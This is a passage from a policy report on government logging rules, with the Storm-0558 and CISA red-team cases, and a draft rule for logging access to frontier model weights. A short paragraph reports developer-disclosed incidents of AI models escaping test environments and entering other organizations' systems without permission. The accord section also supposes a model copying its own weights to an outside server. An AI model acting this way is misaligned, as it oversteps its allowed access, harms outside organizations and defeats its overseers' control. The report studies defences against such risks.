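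Nick Leiserson, the former White House official who warned that agencies would stop budgeting for logging, objected mainly that OMB published the memorandum before the LRA. "Moving from that to nothing is not ideal," he told CyberScoop, and he saw no reason OMB could not have published the two together. CISA met its deadline, so the gap before the new guidance was no longer than planned.

Agencies may also get less help than they need. M-26-14 requires CISA to give them technical support, such as workshops, training or direct assistance, but CISA is also rebuilding after staffing cuts and carrying out a yearlong review of its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The article appeared on 26 October, about three weeks before the plans were due, so the review will probably overlap with all the remaining deadlines.

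OMB could have avoided much of this risk by leaving M-21-31 in force until agencies had submitted their new plans. Few agencies fully met the old rule, but keeping it would have given them less reason to turn off logs or delete old ones before deciding which they still needed.

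## What logs revealed and missed in later intrusions

In June 2023, the State Department's SOC caught a Chinese espionage campaign that neither Microsoft nor any of the other 21 affected organizations had noticed. It used an alert the department had written for one log it had bought. The department was still at EL0 under M-21-31 that August. In several other cases published since then, defenders had useful alerts but did not act on them in time.

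### The log that caught Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, intruders broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and private experts, reviewed major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558 and believes they work from China. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

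Storm-0558 forged login tokens, as the SolarWinds attackers had. The State Department caught the intruders with the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes. Its security operations center had spent three years dealing with odd mailbox activity and had used the log to work out which applications normally opened the department's mail. A custom rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised an alert when mailbox access departed from that pattern.

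The SOC noticed unusual activity on 15 June and received several of these alerts the next day. They could easily have been false alarms, which the rule had produced before, and analysts rated the event as only moderate, but they contacted Microsoft that day. By 19 June, after working through a holiday weekend, they knew that the intruders had entered six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. The department later told the FBI that access to its mailboxes had started on 13 June, which would mean the SOC noticed it in about two days.

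The Commerce Department faced the same intruders without the log.

| | State | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Had the mailbox access log beforehand | Yes, through a premium license | No |
| Learned of the intrusion | 15–16 June, from its own monitoring | 23 June, from Microsoft |
| Earliest access reported | 13 June | 6 June, though Microsoft first said 21 June |
| Could examine past mailbox access | Yes | Only from the partial logs Microsoft shared |

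Microsoft turned on the log for Commerce after the attack but could not supply older records because it had never collected them. British investigators also lacked older records, so they could not check Microsoft's account of what the intruders had done earlier.

CISA tested how useful the log was by re-creating the email theft as closely as it could without the stolen key. The agency concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving MailItemsAccessed records. This is good evidence that the log could reveal such a theft, but someone still had to analyze it. The board heard that few organizations studied the log in detail because it was so large.

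Commerce was also at EL0 that August, so M-21-31's tiers did not show which of the two departments could detect this intruder.

### Microsoft's free logs

The board wanted cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs. It recommended that providers give customers free records of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, and keep these records for at least six months by default.

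Microsoft had already started making the change. Kahsen (2024) announced in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook* that the remaining US government customers would get the expanded logs, including MailItemsAccessed, within 30 days. Microsoft would also keep standard audit logs for 180 days instead of 90. CISA expected the new data to help more agencies meet M-21-31.

Agencies still had to turn on two logs that Microsoft left off by default, which record what users search for in their email and in shared files. Search terms can reveal what an intruder was after, so an agency that never turned these logs on would lose useful evidence. The 180-day retention period was also too short to meet either OMB memorandum, so an agency relying on standard logs has to copy them elsewhere before they expire.

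Kahsen warned that the change could increase the data flowing into an agency's SIEM up to tenfold. At the earlier estimate of $1 a gigabyte, the yearly bill for an agency that had been loading 100 gigabytes of these logs a day could rise from $36,500 to $365,000.

CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) came out 19 months after the State Department's alert. It explains how to check that the logs are on, load them into two common SIEM products and search them for signs of stolen credentials or data. Its sample searches, which agencies can adapt, should help a small agency that does not have three years to develop its own rules. The agency's staff must still run the searches and investigate the results.

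### The theft that left no record

Microsoft had good evidence of how Storm-0558 used the stolen signing key, but could not establish how the group had got it.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to mark login tokens for consumer accounts as genuine. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. A separate flaw allowed tokens signed with the key to open organizations' mailboxes too. Once Microsoft had invalidated the key, its own systems no longer used it, so investigators could treat any further use as malicious. This helped them trace the intruders through Microsoft's logs and identify the victims.

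Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months later, it still had not determined how the theft happened.

In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), Microsoft said that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and that an automatic snapshot of the crashed program captured the key by mistake. It said staff then moved the snapshot to a network connected to the internet, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft "due to log retention policies", but called this the most probable route.

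In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its account because it had never found a snapshot containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff had mistakenly let the key out of its secure environment and that the intruders had reached it through an engineer's account. The Cyber Safety Review Board found no logs showing that the key had been in a snapshot or been copied from one. The board also considered it unresolved whether the intruders had taken other keys.

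Microsoft's wording suggests that the relevant logs had expired, but some of the necessary events may never have been logged. Keeping logs for longer could have solved only the first problem. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft discovered the misuse of the key on 26 June 2023. The table shows how far back logs would have reached on that date under different retention periods.

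| Retention period | Oldest log on 26 June 2023 | Covers the 2021 intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days, Microsoft's present default for customers' audit logs | 28 December 2022 | No |
| 12 months, M-26-14's minimum | 26 June 2022 | No |
| 30 months, M-21-31's usual minimum | 26 December 2020 | Yes |
| The key's active life plus two years, as the board recommended | 2016, when Microsoft created the key | Yes |

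Neither memorandum was written for Microsoft's consumer login system, so this compares only the periods and doesn't show what Microsoft was required to do. It is still a strong argument against a one-year limit for the most sensitive secrets, because a thief may wait years before using what they took, and the owner may have no reason to look for a theft until then.

The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to their signing keys and to the systems that hold them, and analyze those logs continuously. It suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more.

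This is probably the closest precedent for a theft of model weights, although a developer could be in a worse position than Microsoft. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and this eventually exposed the theft, whereas someone with stolen weights could run them on other computers without contacting the developer. The snapshot theory also suggests that a log covering only a secret's official storage location could miss access to a copy in another file.

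### Five months inside a civilian agency

On 11 July 2024, CISA published a report about a 2023 red-team exercise, an authorized mock attack, at a large unnamed civilian agency. The exercise lasted about eight months. For the first five, the team imitated a foreign intelligence service without warning the agency's security operations center (SOC). It took full control of the agency's main Windows network, reached several high value assets and got into a partner organization. After five months, the team had to tell the SOC about the intrusion.

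By then, the agency's security tools had detected and quarantined some of the team's software, including the program that first got the team into the Windows network, but the SOC did not always read those alerts as part of its daily routine. System administrators had also spent weeks investigating strange network activity without the SOC knowing. CISA found several other problems with how the agency collected and used its logs.

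The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the time the team revealed itself, logs from at least the first two months would normally have expired. M-21-31's one-year minimum for active storage would have covered the whole intrusion. Hardware failures and limited network capacity also caused gaps. In other cases the agency captured important data but moved it to cold storage before anyone analyzed it.

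Some records contained too little detail. On one group of servers, the command log recorded each program's name but not its location, so a malicious program with a familiar name looked normal. The defenders did not monitor DNS traffic for signs of intruders because they believed their parent organization was doing it. A department with several security operations centers could easily make the same mistake unless it assigned responsibility for each log.

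Investigators also trusted evidence that the team could have altered. The team had changed file timestamps, which led investigators to misjudge when the break-in had happened. Investigators also captured network traffic on machines the team controlled, where the team could watch them work.

The agency worked out the full extent of the attack only by combining records from individual machines with records of logins and of internal and external network traffic. The team had left the agency's logs intact so that defenders could study them, but a real intruder might have deleted them.

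CISA also found that some of the agency's policies led it to collect too much useless data, which slowed investigations. This supports Vought's later complaint about M-21-31, but the agency was also losing important logs after two or three months. It needed to collect less of some data and keep other data for longer.

### A missed alert in a real breach

In September 2025, CISA described a real breach at another large civilian agency. The intruders got in on 11 July 2024 through a flaw that the developers of some map-sharing software had disclosed less than two weeks earlier.

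| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Intruders enter the first server |
| 15 July | A security tool detects their software there, but nobody notices the alert |
| 24 July | Intruders enter a second server through the same flaw |
| 31 July | Intruders reach a database server, where the tool flags a suspicious file |
| 1 August | The agency sees the alert and isolates the database server and first server |
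| 6 August | Last known activity by the intruders, on the second server |

If an analyst had acted on the first alert, the agency would have had nine days to find the flaw and fix it on the second server, and 16 days to stop the intruders before they reached the database. It would not have needed more logs to do this. However, one web server had no endpoint protection, which was a real gap.

Once CISA arrived, it reconstructed much of the attack from web logs, records from individual machines and traces left on disks. But it could not recover most of the intruders' files from the first server, or determine how they gained greater privileges after taking over accounts that ran web services.

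The agency also could not give CISA remote access to its SIEM, so investigators could not review all the available logs at first. CISA needed approval from an internal board before it could install its own tools. By then, CISA had been entitled under M-21-31 to request logs for almost three years, but this agency had not tested its incident response plan for a long time and had no procedure for letting outside investigators in. A short rehearsal would probably have exposed the problem.

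### Two tests and a leak in 2026

CISA reported in August 2026 on red-team exercises it had run simultaneously at two organizations, one in the government services and facilities sector and the other a water utility. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the methods were nearly identical, but the defenders responded differently.

At the utility, three employees clicked a malicious link, and the security operations center isolated their computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Staff who knew about the test had to give the testers access to another machine so it could continue. The testers then reached sensitive business systems, but the defenders caught them again when they reached a machine close to the industrial equipment.

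The government organization's SOC received alerts of low and medium severity and did not respond to them. CISA's red team saw this by reading the SOC staff's email. Thousands of false alarms, some marked as more serious, had obscured the real alerts. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the organization found out about the breach only when CISA revealed it.

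This is the best comparison among the published cases because CISA used similar methods on both organizations. It suggests that alerts help only when staff can pick out the real ones and have the authority to act quickly. M-26-14's maturity model gives credit for useful alerts but does not measure how fast staff respond.

A CISA contractor put dozens of the agency's internal credentials, including administrator keys for three government cloud servers, in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They stayed there for almost six months, until outsiders noticed in May 2026. After the warning, CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many of the other credentials, according to *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026).

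CISA's logs could not have shown who downloaded the credentials from GitHub. At best, they could show whether anyone had used the credentials, and investigators would need records from the whole period of exposure to rule out any use. M-26-14's six months of searchable logs would only just cover that period.

### What the cases show about M-21-31

The State Department's detection of the intrusion is the strongest evidence here that logging helps, because Commerce faced the same intruders without the log and did not notice them. But State also had an unusually well-prepared SOC, and Commerce might have missed the intrusion even with the log. The case does not show that M-21-31 helped, since State was at EL0 and had been refining its alerts for three years. The water utility, which also did well, was never subject to M-21-31.

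The failures are equally hard to attribute to the memorandum. CISA's 2024 and 2025 reports did not name the agencies, so outsiders cannot match them to their logging tiers. The mock attack began before the EL3 deadline, at an agency that kept logs for far less time than required. The attack shows what could go wrong without compliance, but not whether compliance would have fixed those problems. The 2024 breach came after every deadline, and the main failure was that nobody saw an alert.

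The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. CISA chooses which ones to describe, usually because they contain lessons for others. Public reports may never mention an agency that stops an intruder within minutes, and they cannot include intrusions that nobody has discovered.

CISA could produce better evidence from its unannounced tests. For each test, it could publish how many days passed before the defenders noticed and the logging maturity level of the systems it attacked, without naming the agency. After a few dozen tests, OMB could check whether agencies with better logging catch intruders sooner.

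## What frontier developers must already do to protect and record access to weights

No American law requires a frontier developer to log who reads or copies its model weights. California requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights, and New York and Illinois will soon require the same. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, because developers that sign it agree to monitor access, but they decide what to record and how long to keep it.

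### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current advice comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the US government. The report lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer could expect to stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
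|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading foreign intelligence services on standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable services on their top priorities |

The group behind the SolarWinds attack would probably count as an SL4 or SL5 attacker. Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

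One of their first recommendations was to move every copy of the weights onto a small number of systems with access controls and monitoring. Logging depends on this step because a developer can't record access to a copy it doesn't know exists. Developers can easily end up with many copies, since they save many versions of a model during training and load the finished one onto many machines.

In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers to monitor their weights continuously and to consider measures such as encryption, hashes and approval by more than one person. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells organizations that run AI systems to log what the systems and their users do, so that investigators can use the records after an incident. Both documents are voluntary. The British code also covers AI systems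 in general, so a company could follow it by logging customers' activity without recording who opened the weights.

### Three state laws with nearly the same wording

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) explains that its duty on weights applies to companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

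"Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. It excludes weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same phrase, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it should reach most of the Californian companies too. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 has a very similar requirement for large developers, which starts on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

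A developer could meet all three requirements by describing its encryption and door locks, without mentioning logs. But SB 53 also requires large developers to implement their frameworks, as AGORA's *California SB 53* notes. A developer whose framework said it logs every weight access event would have to do so. Promising only "appropriate access controls" would commit it to much less, so a cautious lawyer has good reason to keep the framework vague.

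Developers can redact their frameworks to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The public may therefore not see the useful details, but allowing redactions is reasonable because thieves can read the frameworks too.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. That is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

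California's legislators also narrowed the duty to report some categories of incident to cases that cause actual harm. A developer has to report unauthorized access to its weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results. If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, that provision would not require it to report the theft until someone got hurt, and the thief might have been running the model for months by then.

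New York could adopt stricter rules than its statute suggests. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already requires banks and insurers to keep audit trails for detecting and responding to cyberattacks, and to store them for at least three years, so it has experience with the kind of rule needed to cover access to model weights.

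### Illinois's audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

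This could give an outsider a reason to look at weight access logs for the first time under an American law. However, *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. If the developer promises in its framework to record every copy, the auditor can ask for the record and compare it with the storage system. If it promises only to protect weights from theft, it could reasonably argue that it never agreed to keep such a record.

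The center calls the audit requirement "relatively modest" and says it will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks. GAO had a much easier job with M-21-31, because Young had listed the logs each agency had to keep and the agencies could not set their own standard.

### The EU's code comes closest

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives companies one way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to Meta.

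Under the security chapter, a developer must keep an internal registry of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights. It must control and monitor access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage. It must also encrypt the weights and review who and what may access them at least every six months.

A developer can hardly monitor access without producing some kind of log, so this is the nearest existing equivalent to M-21-31 for weights. But the chapter has no equivalent of Young's list of fields or the 30-month retention period. A developer could watch for suspicious copying, delete the records after a month and still believe it had complied. An employee who copied weights from one company server to another might not set off the alert, even if the second server was much easier to steal from. Developers may also replace a listed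 measure with another that serves the same purpose.

The code is stricter than California law about reporting theft. A developer has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, even if nobody was injured.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the act against these companies since August 2026. It can demand documents, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a $600 million fine, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

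### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government once paid more attention to weights. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden then issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

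On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

| Layer | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways |
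| 2 | Have an internal team check that these controls work |
| 3 | Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them |
| 4 | Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work |

All of this concerns what models might do and does not deal directly with people stealing them. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that would presumably count as unintended access, so the controls should cover it, but they would not need to cover an engineer who copied the same file there.

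On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies could choose to include logs of access to weights in their minimum standards.

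*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on outside verification organizations without binding federal safety standards. The comparison of these bills does not mention weight security. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties but does not mention weight security either.

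Of the three, the SAFE AI Act looks the most promising for protecting weights, because the regulator could add weight security to the standards and the evaluators would already be inside the companies. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, comes rather late to protect weights, since a thief can steal a model as soon as it is trained.

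### What developers have promised

Developers have published more about how they restrict access to weights than about how they record it.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring more than one person to approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights. OpenAI also allows its research systems to send data only to internet addresses on an approved list. As a backup, it uses "detective controls", which must depend on logs of some kind, but it doesn't specify which events it records or how long it keeps the logs.

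When Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Limiting the transfer speed works because weights are so large. A one-terabyte file would take about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. If staff at a security operations center read the alerts, that should give them time to notice the transfer.

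The standard Anthropic was applying did not aim to stop the most capable state attackers, or insiders who already had access to the systems that process weights. Such insiders are hard to keep out because they need access to do their jobs, so a good log is especially useful against them. It would help to know whether Anthropic keeps one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends roughly RAND's SL2 for models that reach some of its danger thresholds and higher RAND levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These are recommendations for developers, so they don't show which level Google has reached. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) aims for security good enough to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a government. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) promises to let only a small number of experts access the models it considers most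 dangerous, and to prevent theft of those models as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

None of these documents gives much detail about inventories of copies. The clearest public commitment to keep an inventory seems to be the registry in the EU's code.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked much less than developers have promised. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold certificates for ISO 27001, an international security standard that requires organizations to produce, protect and analyze logs. An accredited auditor must inspect a company before certifying it. But the company chooses which systems the certificate covers, so the auditor may have examined a service for business customers but not the storage where researchers keep unreleased weights.

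Some outside assessors now work inside developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These groups specialize in models' behavior and internal workings. They may well notice careless security, but auditing access logs takes different skills, and OpenAI's assessors could do it only if their agreements allowed it.

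Recent incidents are a good reason to want such an audit, because they show that a developer can be wrong about what its systems can connect to. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These cases don't show that weights could have left the same way, since developers may guard the systems that hold weights much more tightly.

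The table covers the existing duties and promises, along with the SAFE AI Act as its sponsors have described it.

| Duty | Source | Are weight access logs named? | Who may inspect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe how the developer secures unreleased weights | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | No | No routine inspector; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Same | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No routine inspector named; the Department of Financial Services can write rules |
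| Same, with a yearly audit | Illinois's SB 315, from January 2028 | No | An independent auditor, if the logs bear on the developer's framework |
| Keep a registry of copies and monitor access to them | EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | Monitoring is, but not the records' contents or retention | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents |
| Control what models do, and hire an outside auditor | White House accord, voluntary | No | The auditor, if the developer includes them |
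| Restrict access and limit outbound data | Developers' own policies | Only in general terms | Anyone the developer allows |
| Meet federal safety standards | SAFE AI Act, a draft | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Possibly government evaluators |

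## Drafting a logging rule for access to model weights

Published proposals contain most parts of a logging rule for model weights, but none seems to combine them in the detail that Young gave federal agencies. The rule drafted here draws on those proposals and fills the gaps with new suggestions. The draft assumes that a legislature has given a regulator the power to issue the rule. It would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, California's threshold.

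### What others have proposed

The 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues comes closest to a logging rule for model weights. At its lowest security level, SL1, a developer logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, it also logs access to any code that can reach the weights, keeps the records in a store that nobody can edit, and either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. SL3 adds a record of each authorized copy, and SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs. Nevo and colleagues meant the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard, which may be why they seem to have set no rules for log retention or scoring.

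Access logs get less attention elsewhere. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights includes encryption, access limits and a central inventory of models, but no access log. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for stopping attacks by the most capable states. It calls for close monitoring of the staff who handle weights but does not set out a log of who reads the weights. It relies more on hardware that caps how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing government baselines, so the lack of a log is not an argument against logging.

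Some proposals address related problems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger of events and decisions over a model's life, from the choice of data to incident response. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends write-once storage and approval by several people to prevent secret changes to a model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests signed ledgers of a model's saved versions and its outputs.

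The table sets out the draft rule and where each part comes from.

| Part | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file with more than 5 percent of an unreleased frontier model's weights, in any format | New, based on RAND's estimates |
| Events | Every weight access event, plus changes to keys, permissions, logging and the code that reads weights | RAND and M-21-31 |
| Fields | Twelve, including the amount of data | Partly M-21-31, partly new |
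| Retention | Until two years after the developer publishes the weights or deletes the last copy, and at least 30 months | M-21-31 and the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice on signing keys |
| Second copy | A full copy with a separate team, and hashes with an outside custodian | Earlier work on hashing; the division is new |
| Readers | The SOC daily, an auditor yearly, the government after a suspected theft | Partly M-26-14 |
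| Scoring | Three separate measures, one of them a drill | Partly M-26-14 and RAND; the drill's design is new |

### Which files count

A rule that covered only the finished model that customers use would miss other versions that might serve a thief nearly as well, such as a checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the final week, a version fine-tuned for one customer, or a compressed copy. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves would settle for 4 bits per weight. At that precision, a 1-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes.

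Part of a model may be worth stealing too. RAND thought a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities but was unsure whether 1 percent would be of any use. The draft's 5 percent threshold is a guess between those figures, and the regulator should revisit it as researchers learn more. The threshold should also apply to sets of files, or a developer could avoid the rule by splitting a model into 30 pieces.

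The rule would cover backups and any other file that contains weights, such as an automatic snapshot of a crashed program. It would also cover copies at cloud providers, and a developer should have to require its provider, by contract, to supply access records, including records of what the provider's own staff did. The rule would not cover weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

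The developer also needs a registry of copies of the weights, the kind of inventory that SBA struggled to maintain even after reaching EL3. A developer that saved a 1-terabyte checkpoint every two hours during a 90-day training run would have 1,080 checkpoints to register.

Keeping fewer copies would help, but *AI Integrity* recommends storing a checkpoint at each training step so that investigators can trace tampering, and each checkpoint is another file to guard. A reasonable compromise is to keep a hash of every checkpoint, delete most of the checkpoints and log each deletion. The developer could still identify a stolen checkpoint by its hash, but could no longer examine the deleted ones for signs of tampering.

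### Which events to record

The rule should treat each load, in which a server reads the weights from storage into memory, as one event. Logging every read would be unworkable, because a running model's chips read the weights from their own memory for every word the model produces. The rule would not cover customers' later use of the loaded model.

The log should also include some events other than direct access to the weights. Like M-21-31, the draft covers changes to decryption keys and logging settings, and it adds each use of a key. It also covers changes to code that can access the weights, an item taken from RAND, because someone who can rewrite that code may not need permission to read the files.

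*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes three signs that an insider is stealing from a model registry, the system where a company keeps its models. The first is a download much larger than routine use requires. The second is an unapproved move of an internal version into production, where it may be easier to steal. The third is a jump in outbound traffic soon after someone reads a lot of data from the registry. A developer can spot the third sign only by comparing access records with network records, so it should keep network flow logs for every machine that holds weights.

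Better hardware could eventually shorten the list of events to log. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a tamper-resistant module that would store the weights, do all computing with them internally and have a very limited interface. If nobody could read the weights out of the module, the developer would mainly need to log how the weights got in, who changed the module's settings and what requests it received.

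### What each record should contain

M-21-31's list of fields is a good starting point, but several, such as web headers, are of little use here. The draft's twelve fields appear below with an invented example of a program loading a model onto a server.

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2027-03-09T22:42:07.315Z | Puts events in order |
| Event and result | load, success | Separates a load from a copy, and a failed attempt from a successful one |
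| Account and type | svc-serve-07, program | Separates programs from people |
| Person or job responsible | job 88213, started by r.haddad | Shows who set the program going |
| Program version | 41fe | Shows whether someone changed the program |
| File | Model A, production copy 12 | Identifies the copy |
| Parent file | Model A, final checkpoint | Links compressed and fine-tuned copies to the original |
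| Source and destination | storage-4, server-1190 | Shows where the weights went |
| Amount of data | 1,000,000,000,000 bytes | Separates a full read from a partial one |
| Approval | deployment order 5512 | Shows whether anyone authorized it |
| Session | c417e9 | Links it to other actions |
| Previous record's hash | 9a3d | Reveals later editing |

M-21-31's required fields did not include the amount of data. The log also needs to identify the parent file because compressing a model completely changes its hash, so an investigator could not otherwise tell that a 250-gigabyte file came from Model A.

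The approval field would allow the quickest alert. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. If the developer requires these approvals, software can raise an alarm as soon as someone makes a copy without an approval number.

### How much data the log would produce

The main decision about cost is whether to write one record per load or one for every small read within a load. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has one 1-terabyte model and its servers load it 10,000 times a day, perhaps because machines restart or demand rises and falls. The servers read the file in 4-megabyte pieces.

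```
One 2 KB record per load
  10,000 loads x 2 KB                    = 20 MB a day
  20 MB x 912.5 days                     = about 18 GB over 30 months

One 500-byte record per 4 MB read
  1 TB / 4 MB                            = 250,000 reads per load
  250,000 x 10,000 loads x 500 bytes     = 1.25 TB a day
  1.25 TB x 912.5 days                   = about 1.1 PB over 30 months
```

The detailed log is about 62,500 times as large. The next table uses the prices from the earlier estimates for agencies, with 12 months in active storage, 18 months in cold storage and every record sent to the SIEM.

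| Yearly cost, once the archive is full | One record per load | One record per read |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $2 | $142,000 |
| SIEM | $7 | $456,000 |
| Total | About $10 | About $600,000 |

Storage and SIEM charges rise with the level of detail in the log, but the other costs mostly do not. Whether it logs each load or each 4-megabyte read, a developer needs the same registry of copies, the same audits and roughly the same number of analysts, because analysts investigate unusual events rather than individual reads. One analyst would cost far more than the per-load log, so staff would probably account for most of the spending.

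One record per load is the better minimum, and it still shows a partial read because it includes the amount of data read. The detailed records would help an investigator identify which parts of a file someone took, so a developer could keep them for 30 days outside the SIEM, much as agencies kept packet captures for 72 hours. That would require 37.5 terabytes of active storage and cost about $9,000 a year.

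Even a developer with a hundred times as many loads would accumulate only 1.8 terabytes of logs in 30 months.

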